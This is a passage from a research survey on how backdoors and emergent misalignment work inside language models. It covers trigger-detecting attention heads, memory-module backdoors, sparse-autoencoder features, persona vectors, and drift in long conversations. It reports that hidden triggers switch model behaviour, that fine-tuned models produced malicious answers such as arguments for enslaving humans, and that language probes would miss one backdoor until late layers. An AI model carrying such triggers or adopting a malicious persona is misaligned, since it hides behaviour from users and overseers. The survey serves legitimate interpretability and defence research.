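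A year later, *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) suggested that backdoors in small language models depend on the MLPs instead. Lamparth and Reuel trained three-layer models on lists of positive and negative words. The models learned to follow a positive word with more positive words, but to switch to negative ones after one trigger word.

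To find the parts responsible, they replaced the output of one attention layer or MLP at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. They then counted how many of the ten most likely next words were negative. In the simplest model, this share was 35% after the trigger when nothing was replaced. Replacing any one of the three MLPs lowered it to zero. Replacing the second attention layer raised it to 44%, and replacing the third lowered it to 8%. Replacing the first attention layer also lowered it to zero, but the model's output became incoherent, so that result is little evidence about the backdoor.

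Other tests gave less clear-cut results. When Lamparth and Reuel kept a model's MLPs fixed during backdoor training, it still learned a weak backdoor, but learning took 50% longer and the model produced 60% fewer negative words. Patching in activations from prompts without the trigger disrupted the model too much to be conclusive. They concluded that the early MLPs and the initial token embeddings matter most.

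The test's design probably favored this result. Each prompt had only two words, and the trigger was the second. The model predicts the next word from the final position, where the trigger already was, so no attention head had to find it or move it. A single trigger word also has its own initial vector, which an MLP can recognize without information from any other position.

### Trigger heads and language heads

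More recent studies use larger models and longer triggers. Gaperon is a family of English and French language models whose developers deliberately included harmless backdoors in the training data. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether these triggers use special heads or the ones that normally control the output language. They tested models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters.

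The team made ten fake triggers for each language, each with the same number of tokens as the real one. They took each head's average output over prompts with the real trigger and patched it into runs with a fake one. The team identified the trigger heads as those that most increased the probability of the first French or German token. To find the language heads, they used no triggers and patched each head's average output over texts in the target language into runs on English texts.

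They compared the ten strongest heads of each kind using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of heads in both sets by the number in either set. If two sets of ten share $X$ heads, the index is

$$J = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

The index ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 for the trigger and language heads of the same language, so each pair of sets shared three to six heads. The expected index for two random sets is below 0.01. In the 8B model, the French sets shared five heads and the German sets shared six.

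The shared heads also tend to produce similar outputs after the trigger and on ordinary text in the same language. The team compared the average outputs in these two cases for the head with the greatest overlap in each model. The cosine similarity was between 0.37 and 0.80 in every case except French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. The outputs for French and German were much less similar to each other. The triggers therefore seem to reuse pathways that already carry information about the output language.

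This evidence comes from whole heads, so it does not show whether the trigger changes which positions the shared heads attend to or the content at those positions.

It is less clear whether the models need the shared heads. Removing them made German continuations much harder for the models to predict, with or without the trigger, but had almost no effect on French in the 8B and 24B models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these models have other pathways for French because they were trained on so much of it.

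The team also patched the residual stream at each layer and each trigger token to find where the model first represents the trigger. This representation formed between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers, mostly at the trigger's last token. In the 8B model, most of the heads with large effects were in the upper third of the network, so the model seems to represent the trigger many layers before those heads use it.

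### Following one trigger through the layers

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, traced the French trigger through the 8B model's 32 layers, numbered from 0 to 31. The trigger has nine tokens and comes at the end of the prompt. The team replaced its token vectors with random noise, which made the model return to English, then restored parts of the original run one at a time. They measured how much of the lost preference for French each patch recovered:

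| Part restored at the final position | Preference for French recovered |
|---|---|
| Any single head in layers 3–6 | About 3% at most |
| Any single MLP in layers 5–30 | None |
| All attention output in layer 17 | 22%, but this varied widely between prompts |
| The MLP in layer 31 | 62% |

The trigger's effect enters the final position gradually, mainly in layers 3 to 7. The ten strongest heads in layers 3 to 6 together account for only about 20–25% of the recovery, so patching single heads is a poor measure of how much attention matters. The measured depth also depends on the baseline. Restoring the residual stream at layer 3 recovered 1% of the preference when the team corrupted the trigger with noise, but 47% when they replaced its tokens with common English words.

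The effect of token order is a further clue about routing. Rearranging the three Latin words had little effect unless their order was reversed. The backdoor worked 98.9% of the time with the original order, at least 96% with each of the four other orders, and 69.8% with the reversed order. Scrambling the nine tokens across the words mostly disabled it. In layers 3 and 4, average attention weights from the final position to tokens near the end of the real trigger reached 0.10–0.12, while attention to the scrambled tokens was diffuse.

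The model's architecture implies that attention routing must help it distinguish the trigger's correct word order from a scrambled one, although these measurements do not show that the shift in attention matters. Gaperon follows the Llama design, in which information about word order enters only through attention. Before the first attention layer, the vector at each position depends only on the token there. If two earlier tokens of the trigger swap places, a first-layer head at the final position can still read the same values, so its output can change only if its attention weights change. In later layers, the values can carry the resulting information about order. This argument does not identify which heads distinguish the two orders.

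After about layer 7, the information stays at the final position. Replacing the vector there at any one layer removed almost all of the preference for French. From layer 28 onward, corrupting the trigger's other eight tokens made little difference. Later heads evidently do not recover the signal from the earlier trigger tokens, so the model seems to detect the trigger early.

Ordinary language probes miss the signal for much of this path. Kulumba and colleagues trained linear probes to distinguish French from English, and in layers 17 to 26 the probes classified triggered prompts as English. The team suggests that the trigger's information lies in directions at right angles to the one that normally separates the languages. But they found no stable French direction in most of those layers, so the evidence for this is weak. There is much stronger evidence that a monitor looking for signs of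 French would have missed the backdoor until close to the end.

The role of late heads is also uncertain. Lasnier and colleagues found important trigger heads in layers 27 and 30 of the 8B model, while Kulumba and colleagues attribute most of the late effect to the final MLP. The two teams used different baselines and measured different outputs, which may explain the disagreement. Both report that layer 17 is relevant, but removing its attention output did not reliably prevent the switch to French.

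### Flattening attention in backdoored models

None of these patches changes a head's attention pattern while leaving its values unchanged. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Backdoor Collapse* by making single heads attend equally to every available position, as Zhou and colleagues did for refusal.

A trigger phrase made one version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct begin its answer with "Aha". Flattening one head at a time in the most sensitive layer reduced the backdoor's success by 40% on average. A second model had a backdoor that made it answer harmful requests. For each of its layers, the table shows the average reduction from flattening one head. The last column is for the same model after the team trained further backdoors into it as part of a method for removing the original one.

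| Layer | Original backdoored model | After adding further backdoors |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 97% | 20% |
| 5 | 97% | 22% |
| 4 | 28% | 93% |
| 6 | 22% | 85% |
| 7 | 19% | 96% |

The large reductions in layers 5 and 11 suggest that the backdoor needs the heads there to attend selectively. Damage to the model's language is an unlikely explanation, because the team counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success for the backdoor, and garbled text would usually have lacked one. The model must therefore have begun producing refusal phrases again. The same reasoning does not apply to the "Aha" test, because a model that wrote nonsense would also have stopped saying "Aha".

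But the figures do not identify heads that find the trigger. The reduction averaged 97% over all the heads in a layer, so flattening almost any one of them disabled the backdoor. If a few heads specialized in finding the trigger, flattening the others should have done much less. The reductions were also similar across heads in the "Aha" model's sensitive layer, ranging from 39.8% to 43.2%.

This may be because a flattened head writes content it would normally ignore, a problem that also affected the refusal test. The unusual output may disrupt later layers whether or not the head had been attending to the trigger. A better test would give the head its attention pattern from the same prompt without the trigger, because the model actually produces that pattern.

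Flattening also tests only whether selective attention is necessary, not whether the attention pattern from a triggered prompt would produce the behavior without the trigger's content. The extra training taught the model a new response, "What can I say", which the original trigger also came to produce. The two columns may therefore describe different behaviors, so it isn't safe to conclude that the same backdoor moved to other layers after that training.

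### Swapping gates and values in a memory module

A cleaner swap comes from a different kind of component. Some recent models have a gated memory, which uses the last few tokens to look up learned vectors in a large table and adds them to the residual stream. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BADENGRAM*, examined a backdoor in a model of this kind with 14.2 million parameters. Leaving out a final smoothing step, the memory writes

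$$\Delta h_t = \alpha_t\, W_o e_t$$

Here $e_t$ is the vector retrieved at position $t$, and the matrix $W_o$ turns it into the value that the memory can write. The gate $\alpha_t$, a number between 0 and 1, controls how much of this value the memory writes. It depends on how well the retrieved vector matches the model's current state.

The model's task was to choose one of five tools, and the backdoor made it choose a particular one when a six-token trigger was present. The team compared the backdoored model with a clean version and combined the gates of one with the values of the other. They kept the backdoored model's memory table throughout. These are averages over three training runs:

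| Gates | Values | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | Backdoored | 96.60% |
| Clean | Backdoored | 95.07% |
| Backdoored | Clean | 8.90% |
| Closed at the trigger | Backdoored | 0.32% |

Almost all of the backdoor's learned effect is in the values, and it hardly depends on how training changed the gates. The backdoor works only if the gates are open, as the last row shows, but the clean model's gates must already have been open enough. Inserting all of the backdoored memory's outputs into the clean model reproduced the full 96.60%, so the rest of the backdoored network was not needed.

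The result concerns memory gates, not attention heads, so it does not show that attention routing is unimportant for backdoors. A memory gate scales one retrieved vector, and opening one gate does not close another. An attention head chooses between positions with weights that must sum to one, so a head that attends more to the trigger must attend less to other positions.

The table lookup is the closer counterpart to attention routing here, because it selects the vector to retrieve. Fogel and colleagues also tested the lookup by making the memory retrieve the entries for the matching prompt without the trigger, and the backdoor's success rate fell to 0.13%. The backdoor therefore depended on which entries were selected, but a fixed formula selected them, so the model did not have to learn how to find the trigger. An attention head has no such formula and must rely on its QK circuit.

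### Features that detect and features that control

A part of the model can recognize the trigger without controlling the response. Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) showed this for the Gaperon triggers in *LLM Forensics*. They trained separate sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, the attention output and the MLP output, then looked for features that activate on the trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text.

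In layer 15 of the 8B model, the residual stream, attention output and MLP output each had features that identified the French or German trigger almost perfectly. But only the features in the residual stream had much effect on the response. In one test, removing selected residual features reduced French responses to the trigger from 82% to 3%. Adding one such feature to English prompts without the trigger produced French in 89% of cases. Adding features from the attention or MLP output did so in about 2% at most.

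Attention may still be important for the backdoor. By layer 15, the earlier heads have already written the trigger's information into the residual stream, which carries everything that previous layers have added, while the attention output of layer 15 contains only what that layer adds. A fairer test of attention would use the layers where the heads first combine the trigger's tokens. Even there, the attention autoencoders could not separate the attention pattern from the values, because their input is the weighted sum of the values.

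Antoun and colleagues call the features that change the response "routing handles". In this report's terms, they concern policy routing, the link from a detected trigger to a type of response. In the last layer, the best French feature activated on 95% of triggered prompts, but only 19% of its activations came from those prompts. Removing the selected features in that layer did not reduce French responses, so these features probably reflect a choice of language that the model has already made.

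The German trigger shows that removing a behavior can be easier than producing it. Removing the selected features in layer 15 reduced German responses from 92% to zero, but adding any one of them to ordinary prompts produced no German. The team suggests that the model saw too little German in training for one direction to be enough. This explanation is less convincing because the team also found a residual feature that produced German in 93% of cases, using an autoencoder trained without any examples of the trigger. The features that recognize the German trigger may differ from those that select German as the output language.

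*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) examines how training creates such features. The team compared clean and backdoored models on prompts with and without the trigger, and measured how strongly each combination favored the backdoor's answer over the correct one. For a phrase trigger in Gemma 2 9B, the total shift was 18.7 logits. The trigger alone accounted for 0.5 and the changed weights alone for almost nothing, while the remaining 18.2 required both. The team calls this an interaction, meaning one between the trigger and the model's training rather than between attention patterns and values.

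Some features follow the same pattern. One had an average activation of 14.1 when the backdoored model read the trigger, but at most 0.5 in the other three conditions. Another was active at 13.0 or more in those three conditions and fell to zero with the trigger, so a backdoor can also work by suppressing information that supports the correct answer. Other features took part in both ordinary processing and the backdoor. The mix of these kinds of features depended on how the attacker had labeled the training examples.

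To test whether such features matter, the team took those whose activity departed most from normal and reset them to their levels in a clean model. Across three models and three datasets, this reduced the backdoor's success rate to 15.4% or less, from over 90% in most cases, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. The test does not confirm the roles the team had identified earlier, because the features were not chosen by role. It does show that the backdoors depend on content in the residual stream, though, as with steering, that content could act by changing where later heads attend.

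A backdoor may depend on a very small fraction of the model. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained on-off switches to find the components behind a backdoor. Removing the 0.42% of components they identified reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 0.4% while preserving over 99% of the model's general performance. The method treats an attention head as a single unit, but it can also work with individual weights, so researchers could use it to see whether a backdoor depends more on the query and key matrices or on the value and output matrices.

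### Finding the trigger and carrying its effect

Different components at different depths may detect a trigger and carry its effect. For the French trigger in Gaperon, the most plausible account is that early heads combine the trigger tokens, the residual stream carries the result at the final position, and the last MLP turns much of it into a preference for French. If so, attention routing matters mostly at the beginning and represented content matters mostly afterward. In the persuasion circuit, by contrast, an early signal on one answer option redirects the attention of later heads.

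How much routing a backdoor needs probably depends on its trigger. An MLP can recognize a single unusual word at its own position, but heads must combine information from several positions to recognize a sequence of ordinary tokens. The trigger's distance from the response also matters. The Gaperon tests put the trigger at the end of the prompt. If it came hundreds of tokens earlier, heads would have to carry its effect to the response, either by attending specifically to the trigger or by reading from a position they always attend to.

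Researchers could also test the account of Gaperon directly by patching the attention patterns and values separately. The real and fake triggers have the same number of tokens, so their positions line up. Researchers would need to patch many heads together, since no single early head has much effect. If the account is right, patching only the patterns in the first few layers should restore part of the preference for French, and patching only them after layer 7 should have little effect.

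## Comparisons of models before and after a persona shift

Studies of emergent misalignment compare a model with its fine-tuned copy. Researchers can give both the same text, so every position lines up, but the weights differ, so training may have changed a head's QK circuit directly. The best evidence so far supports represented content, because adding or removing a single direction in the residual stream can start the harmful behavior or nearly stop it. A recent study also found attention heads that contribute to the behavior, but it swapped whole heads, so it doesn't show whether they read from different positions.

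### Broad harm from narrow training

In the original experiment, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, with no mention of the security flaws in the answers. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, including arguments for enslaving humans. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) puts the rate of malicious answers at roughly 20% for GPT-4o and 4.7% for an open coding model from the Qwen series. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not change in this way.

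Misalignment rates from different papers are hard to compare. Researchers usually have another language model score each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. They count an answer as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above about 50 for coherence. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn that the results depend on the questions, the scoring model and the thresholds. Across 8 open models and 13 training sets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

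Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect as insecure code by training GPT-4o on incorrect advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. They also produced it in a reasoning model by rewarding wrong answers. A reward is a single number and carries much less information than thousands of written answers, so they suspect that the training draws on something the model already represents. After training, one such model sometimes referred to a "bad boy" persona in its reasoning.

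Their explanation starts with the pretraining text, which contains many kinds of characters, including malicious ones. If a model already represents a malicious character, strengthening that representation makes bad advice more likely and so lowers the error during fine-tuning. But the same character would also behave badly in other situations, so the misalignment spreads.

In the simplest case, this kind of fine-tuning is the same as steering. Many of these studies use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, point out that such an addition can learn to add one constant vector $b$ to the residual stream. If $p$ is a persona direction that the model already had, and training produces

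$$b = \alpha p,$$

then the fine-tuned model behaves exactly like the original model with a steering vector of strength $\alpha$.

Some independent evidence suggests that the outcome of fine-tuning depends on the model's state beforehand. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on the test questions before fine-tuning could be used to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterward.

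### Persona vectors and persona features

Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, their method needs only a plain-language description of a trait. A language model uses the description to write instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The persona vector is the difference between a model's average activations under the two sets of instructions. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applied the same procedure to 240 traits, such as "dramatic" and "acerbic", and kept only those for which the paired instructions produced clearly different behavior.

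Chen's team focused on vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination. According to Beckmann and Butlin, these vectors predicted the personality changes caused by narrow fine-tuning, and steering with them could produce or suppress those changes. Chen's team also found that adding a trait's persona vector during fine-tuning can stop the model from acquiring that trait. The added vector already supplies the shift that the training data would otherwise produce, so fine-tuning pushes the weights less in that direction.

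Wang and colleagues searched for the responsible directions without choosing a trait in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They picked the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers, and steered with each one. Ten of these features made the original model misaligned when added and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted.

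The strongest of the ten features activates on quotations from morally dubious characters, and the team named it the "toxic persona" feature. Its change in activity separated all the misaligned models in the study from the aligned ones. Its activity also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the team's tests detected any misalignment. But the feature does not explain all the misaligned behavior, because steering with it made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it state more falsehoods, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire did produce falsehoods.

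In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice had made 17–35% of the models' answers misaligned. They selected about 30 features per model, and a fifth of these caused misalignment when added to a well-behaved model. The strongest was a feature in Gemma 3 27B that activates on attempts to unlock an "evil" mode. Adding it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning.

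Randomly chosen features almost never had this effect, even though they came from the same pool of features whose activity had risen most. At the best steering strength, the average misalignment rate in the three models compared was 0.2% or less for random features and 2–5% for selected ones.

Subtracting features from misaligned models reveals more about what fine-tuning did. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting one feature reduced the rate of misalignment to about 1%, whichever kind of advice had caused it. However, subtracting some features that were very good at causing misalignment in a normal model failed to remove it from a fine-tuned one, so the fine-tuned models may have been producing harmful answers in another way. How much a feature rose during fine-tuning also did not predict how well it worked for steering.

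Vetter and colleagues then looked for web pages that activate the harmful features and found stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these pages did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. This suggests that training on text that activates the harmful features is not enough to reliably cause emergent misalignment.

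Both teams steered their models by adding a feature's direction at every position. They did not hold attention fixed, so part of the effect could still come from changes in attention.

### Training with the direction blocked

If fine-tuning causes misalignment by strengthening certain features, preventing them from strengthening should prevent the misalignment. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried this in Llama 3.1 8B. They added a penalty to the training objective, where $z_k$ is the activity of a harmful feature in the model during training and $z_k^{\text{base}}$ is its activity in the original model:

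$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \max\left(0,\; z_k - z_k^{\text{base}}\right)^2$$

The penalty is zero unless training makes a harmful feature more active than before. A matching term applies to features that misalignment weakens. Across six kinds of bad training data, misalignment fell by an average of 93%, while the models learned to give the bad advice in the data almost as well as they did without the penalty.

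The misalignment came back when training continued for much longer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu present evidence that other features or layers were then producing it. The blocked features therefore seem to be the easiest way for the model to fit the data, but not the only way.

Drake and Eberstadt found similar limits in Qwen2.5-32B. Removing the persona direction from a misaligned model cut its rate of misaligned answers from 21% to 10%, leaving about half of the behavior unexplained. Adding the direction to another model that shared only its initial training produced misalignment in 2.8% of answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. The rate also depended on the training method and data. Training on insecure code with LoRA gave a rate of 3.4%, but updating all the weights gave only 0.3%. Updating all the weights on bad medical advice gave about 22%.

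They also steered models away from the persona direction while training them on the medical advice. This made the final models worse, raising the rate from about 19% to 28% in the 32B model and from about 24% to 50% in a smaller one. They conclude that the persona's role depends on the training data. Chen's result suggests another explanation. If adding the vector during training relieves the pressure to learn the trait, subtracting it should increase that pressure.

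They also measured how much of the change in the weights pointed along the persona direction, using the matrices that write to the residual stream (the output matrices of the attention heads and MLPs). For LoRA on insecure code, it was 3.7 times as much as expected by chance, compared with 1.7 times for secure code. This suggests that part of the learned change is in what the model writes. But the measure cannot be applied to query and key matrices, which do not write to the residual stream, so it cannot show whether they changed as well. The excess over chance also disappeared when the team used a persona vector built from separate data.

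### What a rank-one adapter can show

Fine-tuning normally alters many matrices at once, which makes it hard to say whether it changed where heads read. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) used a much smaller change. Wang and colleagues describe it as a rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. Such an adapter consists of two vectors, $a$ and $b$, and a scale $\beta$. For an input $h$, the matrix then gives

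$$W'h = Wh + \beta\,(a \cdot h)\, b$$

This one term must contain everything the model learns. The vector $a$ determines which inputs trigger the change, and $b$ is the only direction the change can take.

What this implies for attention depends on the matrix that carries the adapter:

| Matrix with the adapter | What training changes directly | What can change in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Query or key matrix | Where heads in that layer read | Attention patterns and content |
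| Value or output matrix of the attention layer | What heads in that layer write | Attention patterns and content |
| Output matrix of an MLP | What the MLP writes | Attention patterns and content |

If fine-tuning changes only an MLP's output matrix, every QK circuit stays the same, so no head can have learned a new rule for choosing which positions to attend to. But heads in later layers compute their queries and keys from a residual stream that now contains a multiple of $b$, so the old rule may select different positions. Such an experiment would show that misalignment does not require changes to the QK weights, but would leave open whether it requires a change in attention patterns.

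Researchers could test whether the harmful answers depend on redirected attention by running the original and fine-tuned models on the same text and inserting the original model's attention patterns into the fine-tuned model. If the harmful answers persisted, the content written along $b$ would be enough to produce them.

An adapter's low rank does not by itself separate the effects of routing from those of content. Drake and Eberstadt trained rank-1 adapters on insecure code and got a misalignment rate of 10.4%, higher than with any larger rank they tried. But they put an adapter on every linear layer, including the query and key matrices, so training could have changed both routing and content.

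Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested how robust the single-adapter results are. They trained one rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, and the model became broadly misaligned. Earlier work had reported that the adapter's vector turns sharply just as misalignment appears. Rao's team saw a sharp turn at about step 200, but it did not coincide with the rise in misaligned answers, and the vector kept changing direction in later phases whether the model was getting better or worse.

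They also found that about 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model. Further bad advice did not undo this when the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, but once the team matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues had restored GPT-4o's alignment with just 120 examples of secure code, and it would be worth checking whether answer length played any part there.

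A more direct approach would be to fine-tune only the query and key matrices in one model and only the value and output matrices in another. A limited search found no study that did this for emergent misalignment. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that, on ordinary tasks, training only the value matrices often works better than training only the query or key matrices. In one test, which involved turning questions into database commands, it worked about as well as training all of them.

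Even that experiment would need patching afterward, because a trained matrix can affect behavior through other parts of the model. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) put adapters only on the query, key and value matrices, then intervened on the output of each attention layer and each MLP. The MLPs accounted for 58% of the measured effect on ordinary tasks, although training had not changed their weights.

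### Attention heads that three misaligned models share

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads involved in emergent misalignment. They trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice, using adapters on both the attention layers and the MLPs. On 168 prompts outside the training subjects, the three models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively.

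For each model, the researchers first estimated a misalignment direction $d$. They used 50 prompts, each with one aligned and one misaligned answer, and averaged the difference between the model's activations on the two answers. They then ran the original model on the prompts and replaced the output of one head with its output from the fine-tuned model. A head's score was the amount by which this turned the vector $h$ at the end of the prompt, in layer 23, toward $d$:

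$$R = \cos(h_{\text{patched}}, d) - \cos(h_{\text{original}}, d)$$

They scored all 368 heads before that layer and kept the top five for each model. To test whether those heads affect behavior, they had each fine-tuned model write answers while the five heads' outputs came from the original model. The last column gives the average for ten sets of random heads from the same layers:

| Training data | Five highest-scoring heads | Misaligned answers | With the five heads replaced | With random heads replaced |
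|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | L21H4, L21H1, L20H8, L17H3, L18H3 | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | L21H1, L21H4, L19H13, L18H3, L22H3 | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | L21H1, L21H4, L18H3, L18H0, L21H3 | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three heads, L21H1, L21H4 and L18H3, appear in every list. If the lists were three random sets of five heads, the chance of all three sharing even one head would be less than one in a thousand. But these lists were more likely to overlap than random sets, because all three models started from the same weights and the researchers used the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model, to find all three directions. The method may also favor the six layers just before the point of measurement, where all the top heads are.

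The replacement test provides the stronger evidence. Replacing five heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers in the finance and sports models and about two fifths in the medical model, without making the answers less coherent. Each selected set of heads did better than all ten random sets. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each, so the exact size of each reduction is uncertain, especially for the medical model. Setting the selected heads' outputs to zero also weakened each model's preference for misaligned answers over aligned ones, at least eight times as much as zeroing one random set did.

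The opposite swap had a smaller effect. Putting the five fine-tuned heads into the original model moved its activations 22% of the way toward the medical model's along the misalignment direction, and about halfway for the other two models. The rest of the shift must come from other heads, the MLPs or the interaction between them.

Haseeb and Tahir also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one misaligned model to another. Measured against a baseline of outputs from the original model, the transferred outputs restored on average between 59% and 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads. The heads therefore seem to do similar things in the three models, at least as measured by the preference between two fixed answers.

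Like other whole-head swaps, these tests do not separate where a head reads from what it writes. They also swap the effect of the output matrix, which fine-tuning may have changed. The researchers add that a head's output can differ because earlier parts of the model changed its input, even if training did not change the head itself. Giving the five heads the original model's attention patterns, while keeping the fine-tuned values and output matrices, would show how much of the effect depends on where the heads read. The two models process the same text, so the patterns would fit without adjustment.

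### Fading attention in long conversations

A model's persona can also shift during a conversation, without a change to its weights. Researchers have proposed attention routing as the cause of this kind of shift. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied how long chatbots keep to a system prompt, the instructions at the start of a conversation. They had two copies of Llama 2 70B talk to each other under different instructions, such as "Always reply in French". At each round they asked one copy a test question and scored its answer with a simple program. Across 200 conversations, the chatbots followed their own instructions much less well within eight rounds, and gradually began to follow their partner's.

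The team then measured the share of a head's attention that goes to the system prompt:

$$\pi_t = \sum_{j \in \text{system prompt}} A_{tj}$$

In the head they plotted, this share stayed almost level while the chatbot wrote a reply but dropped sharply between turns. They suggested that fading attention causes the chatbot to drift from its role, but noted that they had shown only a correlation. The evidence is weaker still because the head came from Llama 2 7B, a smaller model than the one whose drift they measured.

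The split-softmax remedy gives better evidence. It raises the system prompt's share of attention from $\pi_t$ to $\pi_t^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1, and shrinks the other weights to keep the total at one. With $k = 0.5$, a share of 0.25 becomes 0.5. Chatbots with this change followed their instructions better, so more attention to the system prompt strengthens the assigned persona. But the extra attention could make up for drift that has some other cause. Holding the share at its first-round level would test more directly whether fading attention causes the drift. Also, the instructions concerned things like language and format, so failing to follow them is not in itself misaligned behavior.

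Later work has tracked persona drift in represented content. *The Assistant Axis* had models play 275 roles and found that their activations differed mainly along an axis from assistant-like roles, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon. Beckmann and Butlin describe one of its test conversations, which gradually led a model to claim that it was conscious. The model's activations moved steadily away from the assistant end of the axis, and limiting that movement stopped the claims. Fading attention could still have caused the movement, because the information that attention heads take from earlier text helps determine the activations.

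Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on the same conversation with Qwen 3 32B. They edited the keys and values that the model stores for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In 16 layers, they shifted these vectors toward the assistant end of the axis, but only at tokens the model had written itself. When they asked the model who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times without the edit and a language model all ten times with it. On 12 other questions, its average score for the conscious persona fell from 5.5 to 2.1 with the edit, on a scale from 0 to 9.

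The model's own earlier replies, not just the system prompt, help to sustain its persona, and attention heads carry information from those replies forward. But the edit changed the stored keys and values together, so it could have worked through either. Editing them separately would be an easy next step.

### Persona directions as gateways

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that a persona direction acts as a gateway that determines which of a model's existing pathways are active. One model, fine-tuned to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files, later said it would invite Hitler to dinner. Training on file deletion can hardly have taught it whom a malicious character would invite, so the pathway to that answer must already have existed, and the persona direction activated it.

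On this view, content does the routing, in the sense of policy routing. There are two ways this could happen. The direction could change the queries and keys in later layers, so that heads read from different positions. Or it could act inside an MLP, without any change in attention. Suppose a unit in an MLP promotes a villain's name and has the output

$$\max(0,\; q + s - 1),$$

where $q$ is 1 if the question asks for a dinner guest and $s$ is the strength of the evil persona. With $s = 0$, the unit is inactive whatever the question. With $s = 1$, its output is 1 for the dinner question and 0 for others. The persona has turned on a pathway, and the heads may have read exactly the same positions throughout.

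The evidence for gateways is suggestive. Steering with persona vectors works best in a narrow band of middle layers and does almost nothing in late ones, which Beckmann and Butlin take to mean that the direction must act before the pathway is fixed. But late steering would also fail if a change needed several more layers to affect the answer. Beckmann and Butlin also cite work on a direction that tracks which tasks a model prefers. It is strongly active for creative writing when the model acts as an assistant, and for writing a phishing email when the model has an evil persona. If the direction does track preference, a persona affects what the model represents as desirable as well as its tone.

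Misalignment probably has more than one gateway, because different features in GPT-4o produced different kinds of misbehavior and misalignment returned after researchers blocked the main features. To test whether a given gateway works by changing where attention heads read, researchers could freeze attention while adding a persona vector, as Cheng and colleagues did for refusal.
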